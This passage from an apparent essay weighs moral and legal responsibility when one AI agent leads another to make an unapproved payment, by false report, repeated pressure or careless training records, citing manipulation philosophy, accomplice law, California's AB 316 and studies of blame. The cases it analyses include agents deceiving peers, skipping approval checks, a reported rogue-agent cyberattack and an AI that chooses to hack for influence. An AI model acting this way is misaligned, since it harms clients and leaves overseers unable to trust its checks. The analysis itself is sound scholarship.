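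An obvious reply is that Beth had values for the dean to erase, whereas the robot had none before the engineers started work. Mele anticipated this reply with the example of a devil who creates an agent with desires it cannot get rid of and reasons for approving of them. The devil bypasses none of the agent's capacities, because it had none to bypass, but Mele still regards the desires as compelled. On his account, an agent is compelled to have a value only if its psychology prevents it from creating conditions in which it could shed that value. A compelled value can be authentic only if the agent arranged the compulsion itself.

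Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots resemble the devil's creature. A robot can learn, and its behaviour may surprise its designers, but without an initial objective, such as a reward function to maximise, it would have no motivation to learn or act. They count this objective as compelled, because other agents programmed it and the robot seems unable to shed it. In their view, this compulsion undermines the robot's responsibility for actions that stem from the objective.

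People don't choose their genes or upbringing either, but Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, not whether something external determined the agent's character. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then begins to doubt what he is doing and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could abandon its basic objective the way he abandoned the values he was raised with.

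Being unable to change a value isn't enough to make it inauthentic, though this reply gives a lot of weight to whether the agent can change. A mother may be unable to stop caring about her child and never have arranged to care, yet it would be strange to say that her love is not her own. Mele's account can allow for this, because being unable to shed a value is only one requirement for compulsion. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need another way to distinguish the robot's objective from the mother's love. The engineers' role isn't enough, since Hakli and Mäkelä accept that compulsion doesn't need an agent as its source.

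B also fits their description of a robot poorly. If B's developers used a reward function, it was part of the training program and is no longer there when B pays bills. B still has the resulting dispositions, some of which may be easier to shed than others. Letting B edit its standing instructions tests whether it can shed its habit, as well as whether it endorses it. If B added a rule against unapproved payments and kept to it under pressure, that would show it can shed or at least weaken the habit. The habit would then not be compelled on Mele's account, even though it came from A. If B could not recognise the habit as a problem, or deleted the rule at the next deadline, the case for calling the habit compelled would be stronger.

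### Design as covert control

Robert Kane uses the term "covert non-constraining control" for cases where someone does what he wants, but another agent has arranged for him to want only what that agent planned. Designing an artificial agent looks like an example. Its designers choose its goal and shape how it evaluates its options, and the agent acts on its own preferences without anyone forcing it. If covert control excuses a person, it would seem to excuse every designed agent permanently. Letting the agent rewrite its own code wouldn't change this, because it would judge the changes by standards that its designers gave it.

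Companies are designed too, and people often blame them. This may be because a company's directors bring values that its founders did not choose, and can use them to rewrite its charter. B has no such members. Hakli and Mäkelä, however, think it would be unfair to hold a company or other group morally responsible in its own right, because its members control what it values.

Designers' control comes in degrees, though. A developer might tell an agent to look after a client's interests and let it work out what that involves, or might train it on thousands of examples of one habit. The first approach leaves much more to the agent, and a designer's control could conceivably be weak enough to leave room for the agent's responsibility. Nobody has worked out where that threshold would be.

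For B, the answer could differ from one goal to another. Its developers may have given it a general aim of being useful and left most of the details open, while A's records tightly controlled one habit. Engineers could estimate how tightly by repeating the training with different random seeds. If all ten resulting models skip approvals, the data controlled the habit tightly, but if only three do, it controlled the habit loosely. The carelessness of those three still wouldn't be their own doing, since they chose neither their random seeds nor A's records.

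### The causal source of an act

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a different soft-line reply in 2017, which locates the difference in the causes of the act instead of in what the influence bypassed. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* (2020), set out their test in detail before criticising it. The causal source of an outcome is the cause with the strongest invariance relation to it. A cause X has a stronger relation to the outcome Y than another cause W does if it meets two conditions:

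1. In fixed circumstances, X predicts Y under a wider range of changes to X than W does under changes to W.
2. X predicts Y across a wider range of changes in the circumstances than W does.

Tierney and Glick call the first property reliability and the second stability. Marius Usher illustrates stability with two fatal shootings in a place without medical help, one to the heart and one to the leg. The shot to the heart has a more stable connection with death because fewer changes in the circumstances would have saved the victim.

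Deery and Nahmias think that an agent is free and responsible only if the source of the act lies in the agent's own psychology. In their version of the zygote argument, two men each find a wallet and keep the money in it. Danny was born in the ordinary way, but Diana designed Manny to steal from the wallet. Suppose a text message had made Manny forget the money after he decided to take it. His decision would then not have led to the theft. Diana's decision still would have, because she would have foreseen the message and designed him a little differently. She is therefore the source of Manny's theft. Danny is the source of his own theft, since no earlier cause has such a firm connection with it.

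The test gives different results when A watches over B and when A only trained B once. In the first case, A reads B's log every evening and applies more pressure, or sends more training data, whenever B starts to respect approvals. In the second, A wrote B's training records a year ago and has had no contact with B since. The table gives invented figures for how often a decision to pay unapproved invoices would still lead to payment across 100 changes in circumstances, such as a new manager or a stricter system prompt. Suppose A and B are equally reliable in both cases.

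| | A keeps correcting B | A trained B once and left |
|---|---|---|
| Payment still follows from A's decision | 99 | 40 |
| Payment still follows from B's decision | 95 | 95 |
| Causal source | A | B |

If A trains B and then leaves, the developers can defeat A's plan by filtering the data, retraining B or writing better instructions. A can work around most of these obstacles if it stays.

Gideon Yaffe had earlier made monitoring central to his explanation of why manipulation takes away freedom. An indoctrinator who sees his prisoner straying will push him back, whereas someone in similar confinement through bad luck could stray with no one to push him back. De Marco and Cyr point out that monitoring can't be essential, because Sally's psychologists could die as soon as they finished and she would seem no freer. Monitoring isn't enough either, and it matters only in combination with actual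 influence. If A only watches B, ready to step in, and B pays carelessly without any help, A has contributed nothing to the payment.

A trainer with Diana's foresight could also leave and still be the source, because it would have planned for every obstacle. Real trainers have nothing close to that foresight. Gisler and colleagues' teachers used the same method for dolphins and owls, but passed on a love of dolphins and no measurable love of owls. *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, a later paper by Deery and Nahmias, argues that even determinism does not imply that perfect prediction is possible, and that the manipulation argument wrongly assumes it does. If so, Diana is a poor guide to what any trainer could do.

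### Problems with the causal-source test

Tierney and Glick object that one agent's decision can be more reliable while another's is more stable. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliable because she could have chosen many other days or weapons, and the murder would have changed to match. The boss's decision is more stable. If the assassin fell ill or lost interest, the boss's orders would still have influence, and if she failed, the boss could hire someone else.

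Tierney and Glick consider several ways to settle the conflict. If a source must be best on both reliability and stability, the murder has no source and neither agent is responsible, which is absurd. If being best on one is enough, both are responsible, but so is Manny, whom the test was meant to excuse, because he does as well as Diana on reliability. Giving priority to reliability excuses the boss, while giving it to stability excuses the assassin. Making sourcehood a matter of degree avoids these results, but Manny and Danny then have equally strong connections to their thefts, so the test again fails to excuse Manny.

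Stability also picks out causes that aren't responsible for anything. Suppose a distracted driver hits a pothole and crashes, and the pothole would have led to a crash under a wider range of conditions than the distraction would. Filling the pothole may be the best way to prevent another crash, but the driver is still to blame for this one. Tierney and Glick conclude that facts about where to intervene don't settle who is responsible. Likewise, if A keeps correcting B, A may be the best place to intervene, but B may still know that the approval is missing and not care.

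Manipulation that succeeds by luck causes more trouble for the test. De Marco and Cyr describe an inexperienced neurosurgeon who tries to turn a kind woman, Nelida, into a killer. He succeeds by pure luck, and she kills her neighbour. When he tries the operation on others, most die, and one survivor develops an unrelated obsession. Because almost any small change would have made his plan fail, the test counts Nelida's own decision as the source of the killing. But she seems no more responsible than Sally, whose manipulators were experts. Likewise, if A tried to corrupt a hundred agents and succeeded only with B, the test would count B's carelessness as its own, even though exactly the same B would have an excuse if A had been more skilful.

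The test measures A's control over the payment better than it measures whether B's carelessness is B's own. A's control can change without any change in what B cares about.

### Experiments on manipulated agents

Deery and Nahmias say that experiments in which people judged manipulated agents support their view. De Marco and Cyr disagree. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) compared cases where the manipulated person did what the manipulator intended with cases where the act was an accidental result. The difference in blame was small, and none of the cases involved a change of character as radical as Sally's. These results are some evidence that a manipulator's intention affects people's judgements, but not that it explains why they excuse Sally.

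Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) ran a series of studies to find out why people excuse manipulated agents. In one of their stories, someone drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill, and he does. In another, a nut falls into his coffee, and because he would rather kill someone than be scalded, he flips the table and kills the person in front of him. Only the first story has a manipulator, but De Marco and Cyr point out another difference. The drug gives the businessman a desire that seems foreign to him, whereas the coffee only triggers a preference he already had. Either difference could lead people to excuse him in the first story.

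An experiment with four stories could test whether people blame B less because A intended the result or because A replaced B's values. In two stories, A's training would turn a careful B into a careless one, once on purpose and once by accident. In the other two, a message from A would trigger carelessness that B already had, again once on purpose and once by accident. If people respond to A's intention, they should blame B less in the deliberate stories than in the accidental ones. If they respond to the change in values, they should blame B less in the training stories than in the message stories.

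People may blame A more without blaming B less. Tierney and Glick cite experiments by David Lagnado and colleagues in which people did not treat responsibility as a fixed total to divide among those involved. The experimenter should therefore ask about A and B separately instead of asking people to split 100% between them.

### Intentional and blind training

Suppose B could have become careless in any of three ways. A might have left the approvals out of its sample records to corrupt B, A might have left them out through its own carelessness, or a software fault might have deleted them from complete records. If the final data are identical in every case, B could end up with the same weights. Its present values would then be the same, and the training would have bypassed its judgement to the same extent. If ownership depends on either of these, A's intention doesn't affect whether the carelessness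 is B's own.

Some philosophers think a manipulator's intention does matter. Robyn Repko Waller argues that an agent deserves less blame for an act if someone else effectively intended it and brought it about by intervening, provided that the agent did not arrange this. De Marco and Cyr test her view by supposing that the psychologists go to the wrong address and change Sally instead of their intended target. Nobody intended Sally to kill George, so Waller's account does not reduce her blame, though she has changed as much as in the original story. Similarly, if A wrote its careless records for a rival's agent and B's developers bought them by mistake, Waller's account would reduce the blame for the rival's agent but not for B. It is hard to believe that B's carelessness is more its own because A was aiming at another agent.

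A's intention still matters in other ways. It affects how much blame A deserves, and it helps predict what will happen next. If A wants B to be careless, A may try again after the developers have repaired B, whereas a software fault won't adapt to the repair. B may be less likely to stay careful with such an A around, but that doesn't change whose carelessness led to the payment B has already made.

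It also matters whether the influence affects one agent or all of them. Latham and Tierney argue in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism* (2022) that determinism and manipulation affect our practices of holding people responsible in different ways. Determinism would apply to everyone, whereas manipulation arguments usually describe a single manipulated person in an otherwise normal world. Every language model gets its dispositions from training, so the fact that B did too can't make its goals less its own than another model's. But if B once insisted on approvals and A's records trained that out of it, that is a more specific fact about B's history, and it gives B something closer to Sally's excuse.

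## Who is responsible when one agent acts through another

If A's records gave B something like Sally's excuse, we would still need to know what A is responsible for and what the companies behind the two agents have to pay. When one person does harm through another, lawyers may treat the second person as an innocent instrument, as a wrongdoer whom the first one helped, or as someone whose free choice broke the causal link between the first person and the harm. No court can convict an AI system or order it to pay damages, so these categories are only analogies for A and B, but they are useful because each depends on different facts about the second agent's will.

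### The innocent instrument

In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Kaiserman (2021) imagines a woman who hands a man a gun and assures him that it holds only blanks, though she knows the bullets are real. He fires at someone he wants to frighten, and the victim dies. The man has not committed murder, because he did not intend to hurt anyone. Under the innocent agent rule, a court can treat the woman as having killed the victim herself, with the man as her tool.

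The rule assumes that the second person's will had no part in the wrong. The man chose to pull the trigger without choosing to kill. B is in much the same position after the false report, because it chose to pay an invoice it thought was approved.

The comparison works only if A knew, in the functional sense, that there was no approval. If A misread a record and passed on its mistake, A is like someone who hands over a gun that she also believes is harmless. Each agent would then have made an error at most, and an investigator would have to look at whoever set up A's records.

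Kaiserman sees two problems with the rule. First, the man with the gun isn't wholly innocent, since he meant to frighten his victim. Second, some crimes can't be committed through another person. If a woman encourages a man with amnesia to marry, knowing that he already has a wife he has forgotten, she hasn't committed bigamy. The first problem could easily arise with AI agents. B might believe A's report about the approval and still break some smaller rule, for example by paying without logging the invoice number.

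### The accomplice

In another of Kaiserman's examples, a trader sells a gun to a man who she knows wants to kill someone, though she doesn't particularly want the victim to die. The buyer commits murder, and English law makes the trader guilty of murder too, because she knowingly helped. Here the law assumes that the person who commits the crime has a guilty will of his own, which the other person assists or encourages.

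The pressure case fits this pattern best. B knows it has no approval, and A's four messages encourage it to pay anyway. A doesn't deceive B about the approval, and B isn't A's tool.

Courts have required little help to make someone an accomplice. Kaiserman cites American cases in which one person was guilty of theft for holding a thief's baby while he emptied a cash register, and another was guilty of making illegal liquor for bringing the distiller his lunch. Judges can sometimes consider the size of the contribution at sentencing, but the conviction is for the same crime. By this standard, even one of A's messages would make A an accomplice.

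An accomplice's guilt also depends on the other person's guilt. The woman who lied about the blanks can't be an accomplice to murder because the man committed no murder, which is why lawyers need the innocent agent rule. This dependence leaves a gap when the other party is an AI. Suppose a person sees that an AI agent is about to break into a company's network and sends the agent a password. If the agent can't commit a crime, the person hasn't helped with one. A prosecutor could argue that the person used the agent as an instrument, but the person neither started nor directed it.

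Kaiserman would abolish accomplice liability because he thinks nobody should be guilty of a crime that another person committed. For every crime of causing a harm, he would add a crime of contributing to that harm, whether directly or through someone else's actions. This would also close the gap, because the person who sent the password would be liable for his own contribution, and no one would have to decide whether the AI was guilty of anything.

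### The free act that breaks the chain

Kaiserman quotes H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's rule, from *Causation in the Law*, that a human being's "free, deliberate and informed" act breaks the causal connection between an earlier wrong and the harm. Suppose someone lights the fuse of a bomb outside a house and a gust of wind blows it out. A passing arsonist then relights it, and the person inside dies. The death would not have happened without the bomb, but the person who planted it is not guilty of murder.

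Kaiserman thinks it makes sense to ask whether a second person's act broke the chain of causation, though some philosophers of law regard such talk as nonsense. He takes lawyers to be asking whether the first person left the second any reasonable alternative. In the cases he cites, judges found the chain intact when the second person acted as anyone "of ordinary prudence" would have done, and broken when the act came from a condition "peculiar to her only". Shakespeare's Iago is hard to judge for this reason. He lies to Othello about Desdemona until Othello kills her, and whether Iago caused her death depends on whether we think Othello could reasonably have done anything else.

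In the false-report case, A had reported an approval, so a careful payment agent had no reason to hold back the money, and B's payment doesn't break the causal chain. In the pressure case, B could reasonably have waited for the manager, so its choice to pay probably does break the chain. A's messages still contributed to the payment. On Kaiserman's account, events jointly cause an outcome if together they were enough to produce it and no smaller group of them would have been. The gun trader's sale and the buyer's determination to kill belong to such a group, so the trader contributed to causing the death.

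A can therefore be an accomplice even if B broke the chain of causation, and a prosecutor doesn't always have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the helper. In an American case from 1894, a man stopped a telegram that would have warned the victim that four brothers were riding to kill him. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved the victim, but the court convicted the man because he had taken away a chance of survival.

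The training case doesn't fit any of the patterns well, as the table shows.

| Version | Is B an innocent instrument? | Is A an accomplice? | Does a free act break the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Yes, if A knew that the report was false | No, because B did nothing wrong | No, because B was misinformed |
| Pressure | No, because B knew it had no approval | Yes | Probably, because B could have waited |
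| Training records | Only if B can't grasp why approvals matter | Hardly, because A shaped the wrongdoer and did not help with the act | Depends on what B's developers knew |

An accomplice usually helps someone who already has a criminal purpose, whereas A helped to create B's carelessness. B's developers also chose to train on A's records, so a free human act came between the records and the payment. Anyone who read the records could have seen that the approvals were missing. If the developers read them and used them anyway, their choice was free, deliberate and informed, and under Hart and Honoré's rule it breaks the causal chain, whatever one thinks about B's will. If A passed on its carelessness through number sequences that look harmless, the developers' choice was not informed, and A is more likely to remain causally connected to the payment.

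Hart and Honoré's rule covers only human acts, so a court might refuse to apply it to B. That wouldn't automatically make A fully responsible, because an unusual natural event can also reduce an earlier actor's responsibility. If lightning, rather than an arsonist, relights the bomber's fuse, the bomber still seems less responsible than if the fuse had burned down without being relit. A court that regarded B as a mere machine could ask whether B's response to A was normal for that kind of machine.

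It isn't obvious how to answer that question, because the legal standard concerns what payment agents reasonably should do. An engineer could send A's four messages to a hundred other payment agents and count how many wait for the manager, but that would measure only what agents usually do. If every payment agent were like the most yielding model in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, which usually gave way to its peers, paying under pressure would be normal but still unreasonable.

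Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts much more of the responsibility on the receiving agent. He uses promise theory, a method for analysing systems of independent agents, whose basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. He argues from this rule that an agent which can refuse an input is responsible for accepting it, and calls this the Downstream Principle. If a tool gives an agent false results, it is the agent's job to reject them, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it.

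On this principle, B is responsible in all three versions. That blames B too much in the false-report case, because B could check the approval only by asking A. If B had refused to rely on A's answers, it would have had to refuse every invoice. The principle is still a sensible warning to people who build agents like B, and Burgess allows that negligence on either side can shift the balance of blame.

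### The pie fallacy

In *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021), Kaiserman rejects the idea that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, which those involved must share like a pie. Michael Zimmerman had criticised the same idea in 1985. People who argue about A and B are likely to assume it, and so to think that the more A is to blame, the less B can be.

Kaiserman compares three shootings. In the first, an assassin shoots a victim, who dies. In the second, two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough. The second assassin doesn't make the first any less responsible, so there can't be a fixed total of responsibility to divide between them. In the third, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is then only partly responsible, because each merely contributed to the death. Zimmerman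 disagrees and thinks each is as responsible as a lone killer. He argues that every killer depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and that it shouldn't matter that one of these conditions is another person's act.

Kaiserman replies that we treat a missing vest as background and a second bullet as a cause. What counts as background depends on what is normal or proper, so this part of his account rests on judgements that people can dispute. In B's case, they would dispute whether its readiness to give in to pressure is background, as a known feature of language models, or a fault that helped cause the payment.

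Kaiserman's results are the reverse of those from Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives each assassin a degree of responsibility below 1 if either bullet was enough and 1 if both were needed. He accuses them of the pie fallacy. They say that responsibility is more diffuse when a motion passes by a wide margin. But it also seems more diffuse when a motion passes by 100 votes to 99 than by 1 to 0, and their measure gives every supporter a degree of 1 in both votes. He suspects that our judgments depend on how many people seem to be sharing the responsibility. This is a fair objection to calling the measure a degree of responsibility, but an engineer can still use it to see how close one agent came to being decisive.

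Kaiserman holds that B's responsibility depends only on facts about B, the outcome and the relations between them, but that A's conduct can change those facts. The three relevant facts he names are how strongly B's act contributed to the outcome, how far B acted in response to reasons, and whether B could have foreseen the result. The false report affects the last of these.

Only some kinds of manipulation interfere with B's response to reasons. Kaiserman imagines a man who can divert a runaway trolley away from ten people, onto a track where it will kill one. A villain who wants that one person dead has set the trolley rolling, knowing that the man will divert it. The man still responds to a real reason, so he is as responsible for the death as he would be if the trolley had started by accident, although he may deserve praise for saving the ten. If the villain instead hypnotises him into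 pulling the switch, the man isn't responding to reasons at all, and the death is not his doing. In mixed cases, neither the reason nor the hypnosis would have been enough alone to make him pull the switch. The more the hypnosis contributed, the less he was responding to reasons and the less responsible he is.

The pressure case is probably mixed in this way. The supplier's noon deadline is a reason to pay, so to the extent that it moved B, the payment is B's own doing, and A's part in it doesn't reduce B's responsibility. To the extent that the repetition moved B, B is less responsible. Kaiserman says of threats between people that we may lack the evidence to tell how much each contributed. With a language model, an engineer can at least send B the information only once and see how often it still pays.

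### Paying the victim

The client lost 10,000 dollars and should not get back 20,000 because two companies were each fully at fault. But if a court had to decide everyone's share before the client could recover anything, the client would have to wait for an answer that may not exist, and would bear the risk that one of the companies couldn't pay.

Many legal systems avoid this through joint and several liability. When several defendants are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, as long as the total doesn't exceed the loss. If a court finds the developers of A and B both liable for the payment, the client can demand all 10,000 dollars from A's developer without pursuing B's.

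A's developer may then claim contribution, which means asking B's developer to reimburse part of the sum. The court then has to divide the loss, even though this is difficult when causes interact. If it sets the shares at 60% and 40%, A's developer recovers 4,000 dollars. If B's developer has gone bankrupt, A's developer bears the whole loss. Without joint liability, the client would have received only 6,000 dollars in that case. Joint liability lets the victim be paid without first separating A's influence from B's will. It leaves that dispute to the companies, which usually have better access to the logs.

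Some places limit joint liability. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, defendants in injury cases remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. What a victim can collect from each defendant for that second kind of loss still depends on how fault is divided.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 protects victims in a similar way and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. If a defective product and a third party's act together cause damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a security weakness. National law determines whether the manufacturer can recover money from the third party. A victim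 who was also at fault may receive less compensation.

The directive compensates individuals for injuries, damage to private property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a client whose only loss is money. It could help a homeowner whose pipes burst because B turned off the heating in January after A kept urging it to save energy. If yielding so easily makes B defective, its manufacturer owes the homeowner the full cost of the damage, whatever A contributed. But the homeowner has to prove the defect, and B might not be defective if A had instead sent a false temperature reading that would have fooled any well-made controller. The manufacturer's liability therefore still depends on B's own dispositions.

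### From the agents to the people behind them

Someone has to identify the people who answer for each agent. In the invoice case, these could be A's developer, B's developer and the firm that deploys both. If A made a false report, responsibility probably lies with A's developer, if A is prone to inventing approvals, and with the firm, which accepted one agent's word in place of a manager's signature. If A pressured B, it also lies with B's developer, who sold a payment agent that skips its checks when someone hurries it. In the training case, the important decisions came a year earlier, when someone had A write the records and B's developer trained B on them.

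Perhaps none of these people could have foreseen this particular invoice. Kaiserman describes how lawyers and philosophers often handle such cases by tracing the harm back to an earlier failure. A doctor who skips a mandatory training session on a drug may not know, when she prescribes it, that it will hurt her patient. She is responsible because she could have foreseen that missing the session might lead to harm. Likewise, B's developers could have foreseen that training on unread payment records might lead to some wrongful payment.

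When agents come from several companies, even finding the people responsible can be hard. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate linking the action to the owners. If the A-corp caused harm, it would pay damages from its own assets, and the owners could also be liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. The proposal depends heavily on the AIs in charge taking care, which Arbel and colleagues expect because the AIs would need those assets for their own goals. A victim would recover little from an A-corp with few assets, unless the law required insurance or made the owners pay.

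### California's law on the autonomy defence

A company might try to avoid responsibility by blaming its AI. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for travel to his grandmother's funeral, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the case to explain why California should rule out the argument in advance, although the committee knows of no defendant who has won with it.

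Under California law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

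The law still lets a defendant offer evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of any other person or entity. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might keep such defense evidence out of court. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified what defendants could still present.

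When two agents are involved, the defenses available depend largely on which agent the defendant blames. If the client sues B's developer, the developer can't argue that B acted on its own. It can argue that A's developer was at fault for building an agent that bullies others. It might also argue that A autonomously caused the payment. The law's wording seems to bar this argument only if the defendant also developed, modified or used A. The firm that deployed both agents plainly used A. A court would have to decide whether B's developer "used" A by training B on records that A had written.

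The law also doesn't remove the difficulty that made people worry about autonomy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) observes that learning systems can behave in ways their developers can't foresee, while courts traditionally ask what a defendant could have foreseen. B's developer can no longer argue that B acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have expected four ordinary messages to make B skip a check. That could be the same argument in a more acceptable form, though a client can at least answer it with test results.

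### Negligence, strict liability or exemption

The attack on Hugging Face turned these questions into a public dispute. On July 31, 2026, Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, said that there should be a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes, but that his company would not take legal action for now. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, reports his remarks and sets out the main legal positions.

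The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI would be liable for the break-in. Employers can owe compensation for wrongdoing an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. For now, the law treats the same act by an AI agent very differently.

Under strict liability, the company would pay for the damage its escaped agent caused, however careful it had been. Under negligence, it would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Matthew Tokson, another law professor, says that some scholars favour strict liability and others negligence, and that a negligence case would depend on whether the company could have foreseen and avoided the accident. Ryan Calo, also a law professor, thinks the first company to be sued could point to the lack of precedent, but later ones could not.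 Proving that someone could have foreseen such an attack "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Whether a court applies negligence or strict liability affects how much it needs to know about two agents. For most of the attack on Hugging Face, it would hardly matter which agent led, since OpenAI was running them all. It matters when A and B belong to different companies. Under negligence, a court can compare the companies' precautions, such as whether A's developer tested how A treats other agents and whether B's developer tested B under pressure. Under strict liability, the court doesn't make that comparison and has to decide whose agent caused the harm. Strict liability seems simpler when there is one agent, but it could make separating A's role from B's more important when there are two.

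A third position is that AI companies should have some protection from lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said the labs were asking for. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press story that reports his remark, quotes no lab making this request. The story compares the coming fight to the one over Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed partial protection. Courts would presume that a developer was not liable if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified its AI, but a plaintiff could rebut the presumption. Full exemption would leave the loss with the victim, who usually has the least control over either agent.

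In criminal law, the obstacle is intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, refers to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, says it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company behind it. Calo thinks the company would have to be at least reckless. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models in order to commit crimes. Those cases are easy because the people would be using an AI as their instrument. If no human intended the break-in, the innocent agent rule does not apply, because there is no guilty person behind the act.

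Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, uses an older comparison, likening the company behind an agent to a tiger's owner. An owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if he never wanted it to hurt anyone. The comparison works for one company and one agent, but it gives less guidance when one company's agent causes another company's agent to do harm. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that an unlikely coalition supports holding AI companies legally responsible.

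### How people judge a human and an AI in one chain

Judges and jurors often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so it matters how people judge cases where one agent acts through another. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which a user and an AI both contributed to hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

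The researchers varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the low-agency version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the medium-agency version, the user only told it to make money, and it chose to hack. In the high-agency version, the AI also chose the goal of making money, after working out that money would increase its influence. The table gives the average ratings.

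| AI's agency | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Medium | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| High | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When the user asked for the crime, participants saw the user as the main cause, although the AI carried it out. In other researchers' earlier experiment with two humans, people generally picked the one who carried out the act. When the AI chose the crime, participants saw the AI as the main cause. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The ratings add up to well over 100 in every row, so they can't be read as shares of a single total.

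Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack bank accounts and the human did it, participants again saw the human as the main cause, rating the human about 84 and the AI about 56. When the AI told the human only to make money and the human chose to hack, the human's rating was above 92 and the AI's below 28. A human who had given the same harmless instruction to an AI was rated 50.9. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer than AIs to depart from an instruction. This resembles Hart and Honoré's rule, in that a human's choice does more than an AI's to weaken the causal link to whoever gave the instruction.

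In another experiment, the researchers added the AI's developer to the story. The developer had either ignored a safety test that revealed the danger or never run the test, and participants judged the developer about equally causal in both cases. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, most clearly in the medium-agency story, but hardly changed the AI's. The medium-agency story now also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which if anything should have raised the user's rating.

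Splitting the AI had a similar effect. Carro and Lagnado described it as a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. With medium agency, participants rated the tool at 78.4 as a cause, the language model at 68.7 and the user at 25.0. The user's rating was about half what it had been when the AI was a single system. People seem to fall partly into the pie fallacy even when they aren't asked to divide a fixed amount and their ratings don't add up to a fixed total. A company's lawyer could exploit this by describing its product as many separate components. The comparison calls for some caution because the groups were recruited for different experiments, and the later group was almost eight years older on average.

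The language model and the tool are the closest match in these experiments to A and B. Participants rated the tool as more of a cause, and more to blame, than the language model, much as people do with a human who carries out another's plan. But the two were parts of one system working for one user. The tool had no settled habits for the language model to overcome, and there was no separate company behind it. None of the stories involved an AI that deceived, hurried or trained another.

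The stories also stated plainly what everyone had contributed, whereas jurors in a real case would hear two companies dispute it. To learn how people judge two AIs, researchers would need to give A and B different developers, vary whether A lied to B, pressured it or wrote its training data, and ask about both companies and both agents. They could tell half the participants that B had a record of skipping approvals before it interacted with A, to test whether a fact about B alone changes how people judge A.

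## Tracing a failure and deciding which system to correct

B will handle more invoices tomorrow, so someone has to decide what to change before then, whichever company pays for the 10,000-dollar invoice. They could retrain B, correct or withdraw A, or change the channel between the two, for example by having managers sign approvals that the payment tool checks directly. This doesn't require deciding whether a machine can deserve blame. Keshet, who thinks language models are never proper subjects of responsibility, could still ask which one needs repair. The best thing to repair may even be something nobody would blame, like the pothole in Tierney and Glick's car crash.

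### Why the wrong repair can look right

The table shows what each repair would do the next time something similar happened.

| Repair | False report | Pressure | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw A | B believes the next false report | B yields to the next pushy message | B stays careless |
| Retrain B to insist on approvals | B still believes a false approval | B waits for the manager | B checks |
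| Require a manager's signature | The tool blocks the payment | The tool blocks the payment | The tool blocks the payment |

A diagnosis is still necessary with the signature in the last row, because a signature protects only payments. If B gives in whenever someone rushes it, it may also change a supplier's bank details or send out a client's records. If A invents approvals, it may mislead other agents about other things.

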